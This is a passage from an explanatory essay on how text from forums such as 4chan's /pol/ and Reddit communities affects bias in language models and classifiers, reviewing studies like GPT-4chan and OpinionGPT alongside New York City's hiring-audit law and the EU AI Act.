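The YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher did this in 2022 with GPT-4chan. He further trained GPT-J, a freely available model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous site 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The dataset contained more than 134 million posts, according to the case study *Automated Trolling*. Kilcher's bots then wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board in a few days, without telling users they were bots. He also released the model, and people downloaded it over 1,400 times before the hosting site, Hugging Face, disabled access, according to The Gradient.

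Kilcher drew attention to the model's result on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In a video quoted by Fortune (2022), he said that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" produces a more truthful model, though he admitted that the benchmark has shortcomings.

GPT-4chan scored 22.5% on the multiple-choice version, slightly better than GPT-J, the model it came from. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives 22.6% as the score for random guessing on the same test. With 817 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so GPT-4chan's score is indistinguishable from guessing.

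The Gradient suggests that GPT-J did worse than chance because it had learned popular misconceptions, and that the extra training made it forget some of them. If so, training it on random characters would have raised the score too. GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers, but that version of the test counts an irrelevant answer as truthful. The score is therefore poor evidence of truthfulness, and it doesn't measure how the model treats Jews or women.

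GPT-4chan also had no comparison model trained in the same way on other text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters, very small by current standards, from scratch on filtered web text. They kept that text constant and added 4chan posts, up to 25% of the data. They then used Perspective to score each model's responses to prompts about 13 demographic groups. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100, before and after applying several methods for making a model more polite.

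| Treatment after training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model at first, but less toxic once both had been treated to suppress toxicity. Li and colleagues explain that training on many toxic posts makes a model's internal representation of toxicity more distinct, so developers can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

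This is a good reason not to assume that deleting hostile forums from training data makes a chatbot safer. But /pol/ is openly abusive, and the benefit of including it may not extend to contempt that Perspective is unlikely to flag, such as The Red Pill's use of "plate".

### Models that imitate subreddits

In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) tried to make a model's biases visible by giving each bias its own version of the model. They used subreddits such as r/AskAGerman and r/AskConservatives, where anyone can ask a question but only members of the named group should answer. They found 91 such forums and selected 13 to represent 11 groups defined by politics, region, gender or age.

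For most groups, they collected 10,000 to 20,000 pairs, each with a question and an upvoted answer of no more than 75 words. To keep the groups apart, they removed people who had commented in more than one related forum, such as both r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. They then trained a separate adapter for each group on top of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. An adapter is a small set of additional numbers that changes a model's behaviour.

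The versions gave recognisably different answers. On stricter gun laws, the conservative version's answer called for more guns, and the liberal version's proposed a national register of owners. The version for women gave an answer written from an Australian's point of view, which shows that one adapter can mix gender with nationality. Haller and colleagues warn that "Americans" here means Americans who post on one subreddit.

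Each version also completed sentences from Wikipedia about different groups, and software scored the results. The liberal version's sentences about men and about Black, Asian and European people were scored as negative more often than any other version's. This may not mean that the liberal version was more prejudiced, because software can also give a low score to a sentence about discrimination against a group.

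Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The published shares for Islam are all consistent with 109 prompts. On that total, the conservative version gave negative completions for 26 prompts and the liberal version for 18. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The results also leave out Llama 2 without an adapter, so readers can't tell how far any version moved from the original model.

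More recent work has examined how good such imitations are. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues (2026) used more than 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about urban well-being, and tried five ways of dividing users into communities. Under all five, they found that models whose community was easier to identify tended to write less like real commenters. A model that sounds distinctly like a forum may therefore be exaggerating the forum's traits, and an auditor who questioned the model instead of reading the forum could overestimate its members' prejudices.

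Training seems to teach a model more about a community than instructions alone do. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise the comments that members of 15 Reddit communities had valued, using a set of 75,000 comments. The best prompted model had an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing, while classifiers trained on the communities' comments reached 0.74. With a simple prompt, models missed more than 80% of the comments that members valued.

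### Partisan text and the detection of hate speech

Bias is easy to recognise in a model that imitates a forum, but harder to notice in one that only labels posts as hateful or harmless. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether partisan text can bias such a classifier.

They started with RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often turn into a classifier. They trained each copy further on text from one of four sources: left-leaning subreddits, right-leaning subreddits, left-leaning news or right-leaning news. Before training, they used a classifier to remove posts that looked hateful. To measure each copy's politics, they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" for 62 political statements. On a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), training on left-leaning subreddits moved RoBERTa from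 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller.

Feng and colleagues then trained every copy on the same labelled examples of hate speech. Overall balanced accuracy, which weights hateful and harmless posts equally, was 88.8% for the copy trained on left-leaning subreddits and 88.3% for the one trained on right-leaning subreddits. The differences were larger for particular targets of hate speech.

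| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning subreddits | Right-leaning subreddits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 | +1.8 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 | +1.5 |
| Women | 87.4 | 86.0 | +1.4 |
| Christians | 87.7 | 87.7 | 0 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 | +2.5 |
| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 | −1.7 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and White people. The subreddit results support this for White people but contradict it for men, where the right-leaning model did worst of all. The models trained on news fit the claim for men, with the left-leaning model scoring 85.6 and the right-leaning one 86.9. The differences between groups are small, and the published breakdown gives no margins of error.

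The models were generally better at spotting false statements from media on the opposite political side. Overall balanced accuracy on misinformation fell from 88.8% for the original RoBERTa to 86.0% for the copy trained on right-leaning subreddits, a larger drop than any on hate speech.

The experiment is still the clearest demonstration that community text can change how a classifier treats different groups. The copies had the same starting point and the same labelled examples, so the partisan text must have caused any differences beyond chance. The experiment also shows that removing openly hateful posts does not remove every effect. However, RoBERTa dates from 2019, and developers now more often give a general model written instructions than train a classifier this way.

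A prompt can produce a similar effect without further training. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models take the same political test in the roles of 200,000 invented people. They then had the models judge posts and memes in the roles with the most extreme results. Accuracy barely changed, but left-wing and right-wing roles differed in how readily they called content harmful. Roles from the same side of politics agreed with each other more than with the other side, especially in the larger models. As with Feng and colleagues, anyone who checked only overall accuracy would have missed these differences.

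Neither experiment shows that ordinary models get their opinions from ordinary training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for that connection in three families of open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones were between 1.7 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones in every training set they sampled. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated with the models' positions at 0.88. If that figure was calculated from eight data points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The training sets were also politically similar to each other, so the study can't show what positions a model trained on a different mixture would take.

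Associations like these can influence what a chatbot writes even after its developers have trained it to be helpful. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used text from the US Congress to find a direction in the internal activity of a small chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing the activity along that direction while the model was writing systematically changed its output. Nobody appears to have looked for a corresponding direction for a belief such as the black pill.

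### What a good benchmark score means

BBQ asks most of its multiple-choice questions in two forms. In the ambiguous form, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "not enough information". In the other form, an extra sentence supplies the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype. For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers among those that name someone − 1)

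Suppose a model answers "not enough information" to 96 of 100 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in the other four. Its accuracy is 0.96 and its stereotyped share is 1, so its bias score is (1 − 0.96) × 1 = 0.04, where 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible. The score accurately reflects how rarely the model stereotypes people on this test, but it is low only because the model rarely names anyone. Every time the model does name someone, it follows the stereotype.

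Researchers have adapted BBQ for countries such as China, Japan and South Korea, where different stereotypes matter. These versions account for differences between national cultures, but not between communities within the same country. Newer tests, such as those by Staab and colleagues and Le Jeune and colleagues, allow open-ended answers, which can reveal a bias that no multiple-choice option covers. The prompts in such tests are still mostly in ordinary language.

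A model's stated opinions can also differ from its behaviour when it helps someone write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes an experiment in which models improved human posts on controversial subjects. The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism when asked directly, but they tended to make people's posts about it less favourable. A benchmark that measures only stated opinions would have found the opposite of the bias that users encountered.

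### When a prompt uses a forum's vocabulary

A similar gap could arise with incel slang. Consider two invented messages to a chatbot:

- I'm a short man and I find dating hard. What could I do?
- I'm a manlet. How much do I need to looksmaxx before I stop getting mogged?

The second message assumes that men are ranked by looks and that the writer's height puts him near the bottom. A chatbot could accept both assumptions by giving a helpful list of improvements, without writing anything rude or mentioning a protected group. BBQ's questions about physical appearance ask which of two people did something. They don't test whether a model accepts a user's theory that appearance decides a person's worth.

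There is little direct evidence on current chatbots and manosphere ideas. None of the studies in this section asked a chatbot to rate a man's looks, or compared its answers when the same question was asked in plain English and in incel slang.

The indirect evidence is mixed. De Kock and colleagues found that even a 2024 model could define most incel words when given example posts, so a current chatbot will probably interpret the question correctly. Civelli and colleagues' results suggest that the context in a prompt can change a model's judgements, although their prompts described a whole person and not just a way of speaking. But Goyal and colleagues found that prompted models were poor at predicting what a community values, so a model that can interpret a community's words won't necessarily adopt its standards. A chatbot might even treat the slang as a warning sign and answer more carefully.

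An auditor could settle this for a given chatbot with a few hundred pairs of messages like the two above. Readers who know the forum would record whether each reply accepts, ignores or challenges the ranking. *Handle with CARE* (2026) uses a related design to test whether models can reproduce the reactions of 207 subreddits to news articles. Its models get the article alone, the article with the subreddit's name, or the article with both the name and the subreddit's description of itself. Adding a fourth version written in the community's vocabulary would separate the effect of the words from the effect of naming the forum.

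### From an association to a decision about a person

Forum text can cause discrimination only if it contains a biased association and a model learns that association. The model must then treat a person worse because of it, and that treatment must break a law.

The evidence for biased associations in the text is good, though stronger for some communities than others. The experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Li and colleagues also show that a model can learn from community text and behave differently as a result. But those experiments deliberately used large amounts of such text. Posts from one forum are a tiny part of a general model's training data, and later training may suppress or redirect what the model learned from them.

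The connection to decisions about people is the weakest. Feng and colleagues measured mistakes in judging posts. Those mistakes could harm people, for example if a platform left more abuse of women online, but the experiment didn't track effects on people. Arcuschin and colleagues found that an applicant's gender or race can change a model's decisions, but they didn't trace those effects to any part of the training data.

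An experiment could test whether training on forum text leads a model to discriminate. Researchers would train two copies of a model, one with added text from The Red Pill and the other with an equal amount from r/dating_advice. Both copies would then assess the same job applications, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the Red Pill copy penalised women more, the forum's text would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with progressively less forum text would show whether the effect persists at realistic levels.

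Whether unequal treatment is unlawful depends on the attribute, the setting and the employer's reasons. In the United States and the European Union, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one sex or ethnic group, even if nobody intended it to. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. A claimant doesn't have to prove that the bias came from Reddit, so the gap in the research matters more to people who want to prevent such biases than to a court.

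### New York City's hiring audits and the EU's data rules

New York City's Local Law 144 concerns outcomes. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each of a fixed list of racial and ethnic categories, and each combination of the two:

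impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so publishing a poor result doesn't by itself break it.

This audit can catch a bias without anyone knowing where it came from. If forum text led a model to reject women, the impact ratio for women would fall, whatever words the forum used for them. But the audit can't detect a bias within a category. Suppose a tool that scores video interviews selects 40% of tall men, 20% of short men and 30% of women. If half the men are tall, it selects 30% of men overall, and the impact ratio for both sexes is 1. New York City has prohibited height discrimination at work since November 2023, with some exceptions, so the tool could be unlawful there despite this result. The audit could also miss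 a bias against Muslims, because religion isn't one of its categories.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including recruitment software, to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination. The data must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for recruitment software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so developers need to check which date now applies.

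Unlike Local Law 144, Article 10 gives an auditor a reason to ask about subcultures, through its wording about setting. If a recruitment tool analyzes applicants' public posts, for example, its developer should consider whether the training data represent how those applicants write. A model that misclassifies queer slang as hostile would be unsuitable even if it were accurate on news text. But Article 10 doesn't require anyone to publish selection rates, and a developer could examine the data carefully and still miss a prejudice expressed in unfamiliar words.

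Many of the systems discussed in this section fall outside both laws. A toxicity classifier on a social media platform isn't used for hiring, and content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A chatbot that tells a teenager how attractive he is also falls outside both. Even in recruitment, a company that builds its tool on another firm's language model may have no access to the model's training data. It can still test the finished tool, but it can't search the data for the forums where a bias might have started.
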